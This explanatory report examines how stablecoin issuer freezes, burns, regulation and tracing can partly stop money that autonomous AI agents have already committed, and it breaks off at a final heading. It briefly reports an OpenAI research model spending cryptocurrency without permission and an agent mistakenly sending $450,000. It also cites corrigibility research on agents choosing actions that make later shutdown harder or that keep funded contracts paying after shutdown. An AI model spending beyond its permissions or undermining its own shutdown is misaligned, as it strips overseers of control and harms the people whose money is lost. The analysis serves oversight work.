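# Stablecoin freezes, exchange controls and blockchain tracing as partial off switches for money committed by autonomous agents

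## Money an agent has already committed, and what it would mean to switch it off

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal by planning steps and using outside tools, often without asking a person to approve each step. Some can also pay for things. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents in commerce, defines an autonomous financial agent as one that keeps assets or payment credentials over time, plans and makes payments on its own, needs no human approval for each payment, and deals with outside systems such as exchanges, payment networks and other agents.

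The person or company running an autonomous agent can usually shut it down. That stops the agent from making new decisions, but it doesn't reverse payments already made, and a contract the agent has funded still holds the money and can still pay it out. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes how an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip. Shutting the agent down a minute later would not have brought the tokens back. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a milder case, in which an OpenAI research model spent test cryptocurrency without permission.

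Committed value is money that an agent has already paid, promised through a contract or locked up before someone shuts the agent down. Several outside parties may still have some power over this money: companies that issue dollar-priced tokens, exchanges that check their customers' identity, firms that trace payments, courts, and the people who administer blockchains. These powers developed mostly in response to theft, sanctions and money laundering, so it is unclear how well they work as an off switch for an agent's money.

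### Shutdown in the study of corrigibility

AI safety researchers have worked on how to shut down the agent itself for more than a decade. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. Rational agents have reasons by default to resist such interventions. A corrigible system tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive its programmers, and repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it creates new subsystems. A funded contract resembles a subsystem because it continues to carry out part of the agent's plan, though it is not quite a subsystem in the paper's sense.

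Their formal work contains a result that bears on money. Let Uₙ be the agent's ordinary goal and Uₛ a goal that rewards safe shutdown. One proposal gives the agent Uₙ if nobody presses the shutdown button and Uₛ + f(a) if somebody does, where a is the agent's first action and

f(a) = E[Uₙ | no press; a] − E[Uₛ | press; a].

The correction f makes the agent expect the same utility whether or not the button is pressed, so it will not sacrifice anything just to change the odds of a press. But the agent then chooses its first action based only on Uₙ in the case where nobody presses the button. It will take an action that scores slightly higher on Uₙ even if that action makes a later shutdown much worse. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes the software for heavy construction machinery and will not accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop on command.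 By the same reasoning, an agent choosing between two payment contracts would pick the one without a cancellation function if that saved a few cents in fees.

It is also unclear what an agent willing to shut down should do. Soares and colleagues ask what "shut down" means for an agent that has begun constructing a building. Dropping control of the machinery at once might endanger people nearby, while dismantling the work would keep parts of the agent running for hours or days. They leave the question open. An agent that tried to unwind its payments would face a similar problem, because it would have to keep signing transactions after being told to stop. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) ties the shutdown requirement to specified circumstances, because different circumstances may call for different shutdown behaviour. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) aims at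 prevention by penalizing any first move that permanently removes future options. Many cryptocurrency payments would plausibly count as such a move, but a penalty inside the agent cannot recover money already sent.

Engineers who build agents discuss this problem as one of rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) observes that payments, messages and other outside effects "often have no literal undo", because the agent does not own them. Of the 435 works it coded, only 27 offered any rollback mechanism. When an action cannot be undone, the alternative is compensation, a new action that offsets the old one. Restoring the agent to an earlier saved state does not reverse a payment, and the restored agent may pay twice if it issues a slightly different request for the same payment. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*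 (2026) defines rollback as a return to a checkpoint plus compensating actions, where these are available. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes standard ways to undo what agents do, but cautions that those responsible for undoing an action may resist. For a payment on a blockchain, the natural compensating action is a payment back, which the payee may not want to make.

### Keys, accounts, coins and contracts

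A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers, called nodes. To move money from an address on the ledger, a person or program signs a message with that address's private key, a secret number. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2026), describes a wallet as software or hardware that stores private keys, derives addresses, shows balances and signs transactions. *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, from the US securities regulator, the SEC, explains that a wallet stores the keys and not the assets. The assets are entries on the ledger. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes owning a bitcoin as simply being the recipient address in a correctly signed message on the Bitcoin blockchain. Anyone who has the key can spend the coin, even if they aren't its rightful owner.

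In a self-custody wallet, only the holder of the key can authorize a transfer. In a custodial account, an exchange or other company keeps the keys and owes the customer a balance, much as a bank does. The company can refuse a withdrawal, and if it runs know-your-customer (KYC) checks, it also has a name on file for the account.

When an agent is shut down, an operator with a copy of its key can move whatever the agent has not yet spent. If the agent held the only copy and the operator erases it, no one can spend any bitcoin or ether at the agent's address. Either way, the operator gains no control over money that has already left.

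Bitcoin and ether are native coins, meaning each is the currency of its own blockchain, and no company issues them or can freeze them. A stablecoin is a token meant to hold a fixed price, usually one US dollar. The two that matter most here are USDC, which the company Circle issues and redeems, and USDT, which Tether issues and redeems. Allen and colleagues note that both companies can freeze tokens and do so in response to sanctions. If a wallet holds $200,000 in ether and $200,000 in USDC, a company can freeze only the USDC.

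A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. Marino and Juels describe how it can hold its own balance and send assets to other addresses when someone calls one of its functions. An escrow contract is a smart contract that holds funds until a stated condition is met. If the condition concerns the outside world, the contract relies on an oracle, a service that supplies outside data. Allen and colleagues discuss reward contracts, including ones for criminal acts, that use a language model reached through an oracle to judge whether someone has done the job. Such a contract needs no decision from the payer at the time of payment, so it can still pay after the payer has been switched off. Some contracts let an administrator pause or cancel them. Others have no administrator, and nobody can pause or cancel them unless the author wrote that power into the code.

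A blockchain payment cannot be cancelled because there is no central record-keeper who could remove it from the ledger. The payer signs a message and sends it to the network. Nodes check that the signature is valid and that the address has the funds, then agree to add the payment to the ledger, and every node holds a copy. A refund is therefore a second payment in the other direction, and it needs the recipient's key. Banks, by contrast, can often reverse a transfer, for instance when the payer has named the wrong recipient.

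NIST's *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019) limits this claim to "normal operation" of the network. Marino and Juels write at one point that no entity can undo a transfer made by mistake or theft, but later in the same paper they list exceptions: controls in stablecoin contracts, the points where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, escape hatches that programmers have written into some contracts, and at least one rollback on Ethereum, the blockchain whose native coin is ether. Their broad statement is true of the ledger's default behaviour but not of every asset recorded there, and much of the value of outside controls comes from these exceptions.

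### Four things that "switching off" can mean

Suppose an agent has paid a contractor $200,000 and its operator now wants to switch the money off. The best outcome is recall, which means returning the money to its earlier owner or to a lawful claimant, who need not be the operator. If the agent raised the $200,000 by fraud, the people it defrauded have the better claim. Recall therefore requires a decision about who should get the money, as well as the power to move it.

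Somebody may instead neutralize the committed money, which means stopping anyone from using it, whether or not anyone gets it back. The contractor can still see a balance of $200,000 but cannot spend it. This may be nearly as good as recall for an operator worried about what the money will fund next, but it is much worse for a victim of fraud, who bears the loss until someone pays them.

Making the money harder to spend is a weaker measure than either. Large exchanges might turn the contractor away, and a private buyer who knows the coins' history might insist on a discount. A discount of 30 percent would still leave the contractor with $140,000. These obstacles delay spending and lower the value of the payment, but a patient holder may still manage to spend the money.

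The last possibility is that investigators can trace the money but not stop it. Most public blockchains show amounts and addresses to everyone, so an investigator can often follow a payment. That knowledge can lead to a freeze or a court order later, but until then the contractor can spend as before.

Even a complete freeze of the $200,000 cannot undo work the contractor has already done. It only decides who bears the loss. The prospect of a freeze can affect behaviour earlier, by making the contractor doubt that the payment will be spendable. Suppose the job costs the contractor $120,000 in time and materials. A contractor who cares only about expected profit will accept only if the chance of ending up with spendable money is above 60 percent, since 60 percent of $200,000 is $120,000. If known freezes lower the contractor's estimate of that chance to 50 percent, the contractor will decline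 the job even if nobody freezes this payment.

Smart contracts attract strangers because payment is nearly certain. Marino and Juels argue that this certainty would help an agent recruit collaborators and suppliers, perhaps long after its own shutdown, and that some of them would not know that an AI system was paying. Doubt about payment would make recruitment harder, but it would also put off honest suppliers, and it would deter only people who consider the odds beforehand.

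### How far the money has gone

Which of these results is within reach depends a good deal on how far the money has travelled when the shutdown comes.

Money that the agent merely holds is not yet committed. Whoever has the key, or the custodial account, decides what happens to it.

An agent can no longer freely spend money it has locked in a contract, but nobody else has received the money yet. The contract's code controls it, along with any administrator the code recognizes. The money can stay locked for months, which gives outsiders time to act, but the contract may pay out at any moment if someone meets its condition.

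Once the agent has paid someone, the recipient controls the money and may well have a legitimate claim to it. A contractor who did honest work for an agent could reasonably object to losing the fee because the agent later misbehaved elsewhere.

When a payee exchanges USDC for another asset such as ether, the trail splits. The payee now holds a coin that no issuer can freeze, and whoever sold the ether holds the USDC. Freezing those tokens would affect the seller, who may know nothing about the agent.

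Finally, the money is spent on goods or labour. Once the supplier has been paid and the buyer has what it bought, recovering the payment, even where the law allows it, does not undo work that people have finished or computing that machines have done.

Money can skip stages, as when an agent goes straight from holding a balance to spending it. One agent will often have money at several stages at once.

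### A million dollars at the moment of shutdown

In an invented case that combines the stages, an operator successfully shuts down an agent. The program stops, no copy of it runs elsewhere, and it signs nothing further. But it has already committed $1,000,000, valued at that day's prices.

| Amount | What it is | Where it is | Stage | Who or what can move it next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | USDC | An escrow contract | Locked | The contract's code, once someone meets the condition |
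| $200,000 | USDT | A contractor's self-custody wallet | Paid | The contractor |
| $200,000 | A balance at an exchange | A custodial account under a person's name | Paid into custody | The exchange, normally on its customer's instructions |
| $200,000 | Ether | An escrow contract with no administrator | Locked | The contract's code, once someone meets the condition |
| $100,000 | Server time | With a hosting company | Spent | The hosting company, which has the payment |

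The person named on the exchange account might be a supplier the agent paid or someone who opened the account on the agent's behalf. The answer would affect who has a lawful claim to the balance, but the exchange can identify its customer in both cases. The two escrow contracts may depend on the same condition, and neither needs the agent to be running when someone meets that condition.

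## How issuers can freeze, destroy and reissue tokens

Half of that million dollars is in stablecoins: $300,000 of USDC in an escrow contract and $200,000 of USDT in the contractor's wallet. A stablecoin balance is an entry in a table in the token's contract. Tether and Circle each gave themselves special powers over their contracts, so they can stop a payment without the recipient's private key. Contract code, terms of service and statutes show how far these powers go, but not how often or how quickly the companies use them.

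### A USDT freeze, step by step

Alchemy, which provides infrastructure for blockchain developers, publishes the full code of the USDT contract on Ethereum. The contract keeps a list of frozen addresses, `isBlackListed`. Only one address, called the owner, can run certain functions, including `addBlackList`, which marks an address as frozen and publishes a record of the change.

The token contract checks only that a freeze instruction came from the owner address, so any requirement for more than one person to agree depends on how Tether controls that address. BlockSec's *Tether destroyBlackFunds* (2026) describes it as a multisig, meaning an address that acts only when several key holders approve. BlockSec sells wallet-screening software, so it has a commercial reason to stress the risk of freezes, but the published code matches its description of the functions. According to BlockSec, the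 person whose address Tether is about to freeze gets no notice or chance to appeal beforehand. That person can still spend the tokens until the approvals are complete and the freeze takes effect.

If Tether freezes the contractor's address, any attempt to send the $200,000 fails. Anyone the contractor had earlier permitted to withdraw the tokens can't do so either, because the token contract checks whether the address the tokens are leaving is frozen. The contractor also can't redeem the tokens for dollars, since redeeming means sending them to Tether.

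OpenZeppelin, a security firm that audited the contract, noted that the blacklist module does not block transfers by itself. The two transfer functions have to check the list, and on Ethereum both check only the address the tokens are leaving. A frozen address can therefore still receive USDT. Spark's *Stablecoin Blacklisting*, a guide from a company that offers bitcoin and stablecoin payments, wrongly says that a frozen address can neither send nor receive. A guide by BlockSec correctly says that USDT on Ethereum can still arrive at a frozen address and become stuck there. A customer who pays the contractor after the freeze would add to the frozen balance.

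Tether can lift the freeze with `removeBlackList`, which lets the contractor spend the whole balance again. It can also pause the USDT contract, which stops transfers for everyone on that blockchain. A pause might make sense in an emergency affecting the token itself, but hardly to stop one agent's payment.

### Burning the tokens and issuing new ones

A freeze makes the $200,000 unusable but doesn't return it to anyone. The contract has no function for moving a frozen balance to someone else, so Tether destroys the frozen tokens and, in a separate step, creates the same amount elsewhere.

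The function `destroyBlackFunds` works only on an address that Tether has already frozen. It sets the balance to zero and subtracts the same amount from the total supply of USDT. The function `issue` then creates new tokens, but only at Tether's own owner address. Tether must make an ordinary transfer from there to the claimant. Leaving aside anything else the three addresses hold, the balances change as follows:

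| Step | Contractor | Tether's owner address | Claimant | Change in total supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `addBlackList` | $200,000, frozen | $0 | $0 | None |
| `destroyBlackFunds` | $0 | $0 | $0 | −$200,000 |
| `issue` | $0 | $200,000 | $0 | +$200,000 |
| `transfer` | $0 | $0 | $200,000 | None |

Only the last step completes a recall. If Tether burned the tokens without issuing replacements, it would keep the dollars that backed them and have fewer tokens to redeem. BlockSec warns against treating a burn as proof that a victim got money back. To prove repayment, an investigator has to find the reissue and the later transfer, and connect both to the case.

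The burn function also can only destroy an address's entire balance. If just $50,000 of the contractor's balance were tainted, Tether would have to burn all of it and reissue the clean part to the contractor. Tether can restore a burned balance at the old address only by sending new tokens there.

According to BlockSec, Tether can freeze tokens within minutes or hours of a request from law enforcement, but to burn and reissue them it needs either a court's forfeiture order or a victim's petition with tracing evidence that Tether has verified. Tether then repeats the tracing itself, because destroying an innocent person's tokens could expose it to a lawsuit. The burn typically comes six to 18 months after the freeze. BlockSec finds that the USDT contract on Tron, another blockchain where USDT circulates widely, has the same functions under the same kind of control.

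### How USDC differs

Circle's design document for USDC divides the special powers among several addresses, all of which Circle controls. A blacklister address can block and unblock other addresses. Minters create tokens, up to a limit Circle sets for each. A pauser can halt all transfers, and an administrator can replace the contract's code.

A blocked USDC address can neither send nor receive the token. Since version 2.2 of the contract, a blocked address can again give others permission to withdraw its tokens, but Circle calls such permissions meaningless because the tokens still cannot move.

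The larger difference is that USDC has no equivalent of `destroyBlackFunds`. A minter can burn only tokens it owns, and a blocked address cannot send its tokens to a minter. Frozen USDC therefore stays where it is until Circle lifts the block. Circle could create replacement tokens at a claimant's address, but the frozen ones would remain in the total supply. If Circle froze $300,000 and minted another $300,000 for a claimant, the ledger would show $600,000 of USDC, and Circle would need either more reserves or a legal basis for never redeeming the frozen half.

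Circle's legal documents suggest that the value could also be returned in dollars. In its access denial policy, which sets out when it blocks addresses, Circle commits to reporting how much USDC it has frozen and the dollars it has set aside against those tokens. Under Circle's *USDC Terms*, a valid government order may require it to surrender dollars associated with frozen USDC. A court could in principle award those dollars to a claimant while the tokens stay locked forever, leaving the claimant as well off as if the tokens had been returned.

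Spark is right that Circle cannot destroy a holder's tokens with the functions it now has, but Circle could add a burn function that does. USDC uses a proxy, a contract at a fixed address that passes each instruction to separate code, and Circle's administrator can replace that code. Tether has a cruder option for USDT, which is to declare the existing contract obsolete and redirect transfers to a new one with different rules.

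Other issuers have similar controls. Membrane Finance's *Blocklisting*, the documentation for the euro stablecoin EUROe, describes a block much like Circle's. A blocked address can no longer send, receive, create or burn the token. Paxos states in its terms that it must follow lawful orders to freeze access to its dollar stablecoins, according to BlockSec's *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk and Treasury Security Management Whitepaper*. Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, reports that Ripple froze about $40 million of its dollar token, RLUSD, after the theft from the exchange Binance in October 2026.

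### What a freeze does not touch

A freeze is an entry in one token's contract, so a Tether freeze doesn't affect USDC at the same address, which Circle would have to block separately. Neither company can freeze the $200,000 of ether in the agent's second escrow contract. A freeze also applies to an address rather than a person, so it doesn't affect money the contractor keeps at other addresses unless the issuer freezes those too.

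Some stablecoins have no freeze function. Spark gives the examples of DAI and LUSD, which are backed by cryptocurrency collateral and have no central company that can freeze a holder's tokens. Their price can still drift from one dollar, and a fall in the value of the collateral can set off a chain of forced sales.

A stablecoin without a freeze function can still depend on an issuer that has one. When the US government sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes many users' payments to obscure their origin, Tether pointed out that USDC made up 36 percent of DAI's reserves. Circle could have frozen that USDC, which backed everyone's DAI, even though it couldn't freeze an individual's DAI. The organization behind DAI later reduced its dependence on USDC because of this risk, according to Spark.

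Companies also issue "wrapped" tokens, which represent an asset held elsewhere, such as a bitcoin that a custodian keeps. These tokens depend on whoever runs the arrangement. BlockSec's whitepaper gives the example of BitGo, the custodian for a token called WBTC, which may be able to suspend transfers or redemptions. As a company, BitGo could receive a court order.

### Freezing an escrow or a pool

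Circle can block the address of the escrow contract that holds the agent's $300,000 of USDC. If somebody then meets the escrow's condition and requests payment, the USDC contract will reject the transfer, as it would any refund to the operator that the escrow allowed. The block suspends the agreement but doesn't cancel it, so if Circle lifts the block, whoever met the condition may still be able to collect under the escrow's rules.

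Circle could instead block the expected recipient's address rather than the escrow. Because a blocked address cannot receive USDC, the payment would fail and the money would remain in escrow, where a refund might still be possible. If Tether froze the recipient's address on Ethereum, a USDT payment would still go through, but the tokens would be stuck at that address, where Tether could later destroy and reissue them. Both approaches require knowing the recipient's address in advance. If the agent has offered a reward to anyone who completes a task, that address may be unknown until someone claims the reward, in which case the issuer would have to act on the escrow itself.

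If the escrow held USDT, Tether could also burn the whole balance and reissue it to a claimant. The escrow's records would still list the payment as owed, but the escrow would have no tokens to pay it. Someone who had already done the work in good faith would go unpaid and have no remedy under the contract.

Pools make the problem worse because one address holds many people's money. In a trading pool, depositors supply tokens that others can buy and sell. Suppose the agent had put $200,000 of USDC into a pool holding $50 million. Circle states in its policy that it can block only addresses, not individual tokens. To stop the agent's $200,000, it would have to lock up $49.8 million belonging to others. Spark points out that depositors could then not withdraw and traders could not trade. In a lending pool, a freeze could also prevent the sale of a borrower's collateral and leave lenders with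 the loss.

Circle froze pools in August 2022, when it blocked Tornado Cash's USDC contracts after the sanctions. Spark puts the amount frozen at about $75,000. Freezing a large trading pool would be a much harder decision. Circle's policy reserves a right to object to an order to block an address that holds many users' funds if Circle reasonably concludes that blocking it would threaten the stablecoin.

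An exchange's main wallet raises the same difficulty, since it may contain thousands of customers' deposits. Tether would take a large legal risk if it burned the wallet's balance to recover one payment. The exchange is better placed to act because it can block one customer's account without affecting the others.

### When Tether and Circle will act

Tether and Circle have similar power to freeze tokens but have used it under different policies. BlockSec reports that Tether's terms allow it to freeze tokens when the law requires it or Tether considers it prudent. In practice, Tether accepts verified requests from police and other agencies without a court order. BlockSec says Tether has sometimes acted on an informal email in urgent cases, with the formal documents to follow.

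Tether also freezes addresses without being asked. Since December 2023 it has frozen every address on the list kept by OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office. It belongs to the T3 Financial Crime Unit, a joint project with Tron and the tracing firm TRM Labs. The unit sometimes identifies addresses to freeze before the police ask. Tether says its freezes follow "appropriate legal proceedings and risk assessments" and regards preventing misuse as part of building a payment system.

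The argument for freezing early is that Tether can reverse a mistaken freeze but cannot recover the money once a thief has exchanged the USDT for ether. Suppose investigators suspect that the $200,000 in the contractor's wallet is stolen. If a short freeze would cost an innocent contractor $5,000 and failing to freeze would cost a victim the full $200,000, freezing reduces the expected loss whenever the chance of theft exceeds about 2.4 percent ($5,000 divided by $205,000).

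This calculation depends heavily on how quickly Tether corrects mistakes. If the freeze lasts for months and costs the contractor a business worth $150,000, the break-even chance rises to about 43 percent. There is reason to doubt that Tether always corrects mistakes quickly or consistently. Weeks and Kharif (2026), in *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto*, report criticism that Tether releases some tokens and holds others indefinitely. Customers also told them that Tether sometimes charges a fee to return money. Tether's published fee for recovering mistaken deposits is up to 10 percent, with a minimum of $1,000, but BlockSec cautions that these terms don't necessarily apply to legal freezes or thefts.

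Circle says it freezes USDC only when an appropriate authority legally compels it to. Circle's *When Open Systems Are Tested* (2026) argues that this rule protects every holder from arbitrary or politically motivated interference. Fortune (2026) reported that Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, said freezing at a private company's discretion would create a "moral quandary".

Circle's case is strongest when ownership is disputed. If the agent's operator wants the money back and the contractor says it was payment for honest work, a token company has no obvious way to decide between them, whereas a court can hear both sides. A predictable rule also lets people accept USDC without worrying that the company will later disapprove of the payer. The Defiant reports a further concern about selective enforcement from Lorenzo Valente of the investment firm ARK Invest, who says a company that freezes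 one hacker's wallet must explain why it leaves other suspected fraudsters alone.

Weeks and Kharif write that Circle's method could take so long that a judge's decision would come too late to matter. Customers of Drift, a trading platform robbed in April 2026, made this complaint after Circle did not freeze stolen USDC before the thieves moved it. Legal orders also don't guarantee that Circle freezes the right wallets. CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets* describes how Circle had blocked 16 businesses' wallets in a sealed civil case shortly before the Drift theft.

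Circle acknowledges that faster intervention is technically possible. It wants lawmakers to create a safe harbor that would protect issuers from liability when they act quickly under agreed conditions. This would reduce the delay while keeping some of the benefit of legal oversight, though how well it worked would depend on who could trigger a freeze and how soon the holder could challenge it.

Circle's documents already leave it some discretion to block addresses, so its restraint is partly a choice. The policy allows it to block addresses without an order if it decides that failing to do so would threaten the USDC network, for instance after someone steals a key that can create tokens. The USDC terms more broadly let Circle block addresses that it believes, "in its sole discretion", may be associated with illegal activity, although for blocks on the blockchain they refer back to the policy.

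The contrast has also not always held. In the Tornado Cash case, Circle froze tokens promptly because it had a sanctions listing to follow, while Tether waited for instructions from law enforcement. After the Binance theft, both issuers froze tokens on the day of the exchange's announcement, according to Reuters' *Tether, Circle freeze $2.38 billion after Binance reports security incident* (2026). Weeks and Kharif attribute these freezes to requests from Binance and the US government. An Abu Dhabi court later ordered Circle and 17 other firms to keep stolen tokens frozen, according to CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026).

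None of these cases closely resembles that of an operator who has shut down an agent and regrets a lawful payment it made. Under Circle's terms, USDC transfers are not reversible and a sender may permanently lose any claim to the tokens. The operator would probably need a court order. Tether's terms would allow it to help if it thought a freeze prudent, but they do not oblige it to side with the operator against the contractor. Both companies would have a much stronger reason to act if the agent had stolen the money or paid a sanctioned person.

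### The GENIUS Act and the EU rules

The GENIUS Act, which the United States adopted in July 2025, requires the payment stablecoin issuers it covers to have the technical means and procedures to "block, freeze, and reject" transactions that violate federal or state law. Spark notes that this duty extends beyond an issuer's own customers to people who trade the token among themselves. It would therefore cover the contractor's self-custody wallet even if the contractor had never dealt with the issuer.

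Issuers must also be able to comply with lawful orders. BlockSec reports that the Act's definition covers orders to seize, freeze or burn stablecoins, or to prevent their transfer. Foreign issuers such as Tether must show that they can comply too.

USDC currently has no function that lets Circle burn tokens in a holder's wallet. If an authority ordered Circle to do so, it would need to add one or make some other arrangement that the authority accepted. BlockSec expects issuers in general to build burn-and-reissue functions as licensing rules develop. USDC's proxy design would let Circle add them without asking holders to exchange their tokens.

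The detailed rules were incomplete in late 2026. In April, FinCEN (the Treasury's financial crime bureau) and OFAC proposed rules that define burning as permanently removing stablecoins from circulation and set time limits for responding to seizure warrants. According to Spark, the final version was due by July 2026. In October, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a final rule, effective January 18, 2027, the same day as the Act. This rule covers matters such as reserves, redemption and custody (*OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework*, 2026). The OCC left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rulemaking with the Treasury.

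These duties require an issuer to be able to carry out orders and to obey them. They don't settle whether an issuer should act before an order arrives, which Tether and Circle dispute. In April 2026, nine months after the Act became law, Circle was still asking for its safe harbor, saying that the legal framework for faster action did not yet fully exist. A payment also doesn't become unlawful merely because the agent that made it has since been shut down, so the Act gives an operator no general right to have such a payment frozen.

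The European Union regulates stablecoin issuers under the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA). Spark interprets MiCA as requiring issuers of tokens tied to a single official currency to comply with sanctions and to be able to freeze tokens when the competent authorities demand it. BlockSec says only that MiCA pushes issuers in the same direction as the American law.

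## What the public record of freezes shows

Tether and Circle carry out each freeze as a transaction on a public blockchain, so outsiders can count them without either company's help. By one count, Tether froze $3.29 billion of USDT between 2023 and 2025, and Circle froze $109 million of USDC. Other counts differ severalfold, mainly because they measure different things.

### How researchers count freezes

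When Tether freezes an address, the USDT contract publishes an event, a short public entry containing the address. It publishes other events when Tether lifts a freeze or burns a frozen balance. A researcher can download all of these events since the contract began. The freeze event doesn't give an amount, so the researcher works out the balance from the address's earlier transfers. If an address received $300,000 of USDT and sent out $100,000 before the freeze, Tether froze $200,000.

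The total then depends on what the researcher counts. If Tether later burns the $200,000, it still belongs in a total of everything ever frozen, but not in a total of what is frozen today. If Tether freezes, releases and refreezes one address, the researcher can count two freezes or one address. BlockSec found three Tron addresses with repeated entries in 2025 and kept only the first entry for each.

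Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power*, filtered their data much more heavily. They collected every freeze of USDT and USDC on Ethereum from November 2017, when the USDT contract began, to the end of August 2025, which gave them 2,418 USDT and 341 USDC addresses. They then removed addresses that the issuer later released, shared infrastructure, large exchange deposit addresses and addresses that had never held the token. They also removed cases in which someone had sent USDT to an unusable address by mistake and Tether had frozen the address only so that it could burn and replace the tokens.

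Filtering left 1,990 USDT addresses and 123 USDC addresses, which held $1.41 billion and $108 million respectively immediately before the freezes. The filtering suited a study of how holders respond to freezes, but it removed almost two thirds of the USDC addresses, so the totals understate the full number of freezes.

### Why the totals differ

*Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025*, by AMLBot, which sells wallet screening, is the count with the widest coverage of both tokens. *Onchain enforcement* (Monteoliva, 2025) adds Solana and other blockchains. Monteoliva runs Range, which sells monitoring of stablecoin payments.

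| Source | Period | Tokens and blockchains | Addresses | Amount frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMLBot | 2023–2025 | USDT on Ethereum and Tron | 7,268 | $3.29 billion |
| AMLBot | 2023–2025 | USDC on Ethereum and Tron | 372 | $109 million |
| BlockSec | 2025 | USDT on Ethereum and Tron | 4,163 | $1.26 billion |
| Monteoliva | Up to late 2025 | Several issuers on Ethereum, Tron, Solana and others | Over 8,000 | Over $1 billion |
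| Wu and colleagues | November 2017 to August 2025 | USDT on Ethereum, filtered | 1,990 | $1.41 billion |
| Wu and colleagues | November 2017 to August 2025 | USDC on Ethereum, filtered | 123 | $108 million |

The address counts agree fairly well. Monteoliva finds 4,320 new addresses in 2025 across all issuers, and BlockSec finds 4,163 for USDT alone. BlockSec also quotes a total of $3.29 billion across 7,268 addresses for 2023 to 2025, but AMLBot has the same figures, so this probably isn't a separate check.

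The dollar amounts are harder to reconcile. Monteoliva writes that the cumulative amount frozen passed $1 billion during 2025. But subtracting BlockSec's 2025 figure from AMLBot's three-year total leaves about $2 billion frozen in 2023 and 2024 alone. Monteoliva may have counted only funds that were still frozen after burns and releases.

Monteoliva also gives contradictory figures for Circle, with over 2,700 frozen addresses on Ethereum in one passage and about 550 on Ethereum and Tron together in another. Wu and colleagues found 341 frozen USDC addresses and 2,418 frozen USDT addresses on Ethereum by August 2025, so the 2,700 figure looks much more like Tether's count.

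*StableAML* (Juvinski, Li and Brini, 2026), a paper on detecting money laundering, reports that freezes have immobilized over $4 billion in USDT and more than $1 billion in USDC. It credits both figures to a 2025 paper by Griffin, Mei and Wang, *Are crypto anti-money laundering policies effective?*, but gives no period, list of blockchains or method. The USDT figure is not far from AMLBot's and could cover more years or blockchains. The USDC figure is about nine times AMLBot's. It might include other blockchains, or money that passed through the frozen addresses earlier, but both explanations are guesses. Two counts from contract events put frozen USDC near $110 million up to 2025, which is the safer figure for those years.

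All of these counts end before October 2026, when the two issuers froze $2.38 billion after the theft from Binance. A count that runs to the end of 2026 will be much larger.

### Tether's freezes and Circle's

AMLBot states that Tether has frozen about 30 times as many addresses as Circle and about 30 times as much value. Its figures support the ratio for value, but they give a ratio of about 20 for addresses.

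Tether also has more tokens in circulation, which explains part of the gap. Wu and colleagues put the supply on Ethereum in February 2026 at about $99 billion of USDT and $48 billion of USDC. The frozen totals they report equal roughly 1.4 percent of the USDT supply and 0.2 percent of the USDC supply. By this rough measure, Tether froze about six times as much per dollar in circulation.

AMLBot attributes the difference to the two companies' policies on when to freeze. Circle's number may also be low because some freezes were never requested. Monteoliva reports, citing the investigation firm zeroShadow, that police generally avoid asking Circle for temporary freezes. Circle is reluctant to replace frozen tokens, so a freeze does little for the victim.

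Most of the frozen money sits in a small number of wallets. In BlockSec's data for 2025, the 275 addresses that held $1 million or more accounted for 75 percent of the value. Freezing more addresses in a month therefore does not always mean freezing more money. Tether froze 1,158 addresses holding $154 million in July 2025, but only 286 addresses holding $169 million in April.

The $200,000 of USDT in the contractor's wallet would be an ordinary amount for Tether to freeze, since 854 of the addresses it froze in 2025 held between $100,000 and $1 million. But the freeze events do not show whether a person or a program controlled an address, so nobody can use them to count how often Tether has frozen money that came from an AI agent.

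### Releases and burns

Of the 4,163 addresses that Tether froze in 2025, it released 150, or 3.6 percent, before the year ended. Half of those releases came within about 18 days, and the slowest took 278 days. BlockSec concludes that such releases are extremely rare.

That conclusion is probably too strong. An address frozen in December had only a few weeks to be released and counted, and 231 of the releases in 2025 were of addresses Tether had frozen in earlier years. Monteoliva counts 760 releases by all issuers to date, or a little over nine for every 100 addresses ever frozen. Circle's rate appears to be higher. Wu and colleagues removed 102 of their 341 USDC addresses when they filtered out released addresses, which suggests that Circle had unblocked about 30 percent of the 341. Some of those blocks may have been tests.

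A release also doesn't prove that the freeze was a mistake. Monteoliva points out that an issuer may lift a freeze because investigators have dropped the case or are ready to seize the money. Issuers gave no public reasons for the releases, and at least one of the released addresses belonged to Circle's own treasury.

Tether burned $698 million of frozen USDT in 2025. BlockSec divides this by the $1.26 billion frozen that year and reports that Tether eventually destroyed 55.6 percent of the frozen money. The two sums cover different addresses, though. BlockSec notes that money typically stays frozen for a while before a burn, so some of the tokens burned in 2025 probably came from freezes in 2024 or earlier. Calculating a proper rate would require tracking the addresses frozen in one year until Tether had burned or released each balance.

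BlockSec is also inconsistent about who ended up with the money. It describes the burns as a sign that "nobody was getting their money back", then notes that Tether typically reissues burned tokens to victims or law enforcement. The second description fits how the contract works. Over a third of the year's burns by value, $239 million, came in June, and BlockSec believes these were funds Tether could not return to victims. That month, US prosecutors filed a complaint to seize about $225 million of USDT in an investment fraud case. If the June burns belong to that case, which BlockSec doesn't establish, Tether may have destroyed the tokens to issue replacements to the government.

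### Addresses that were already empty

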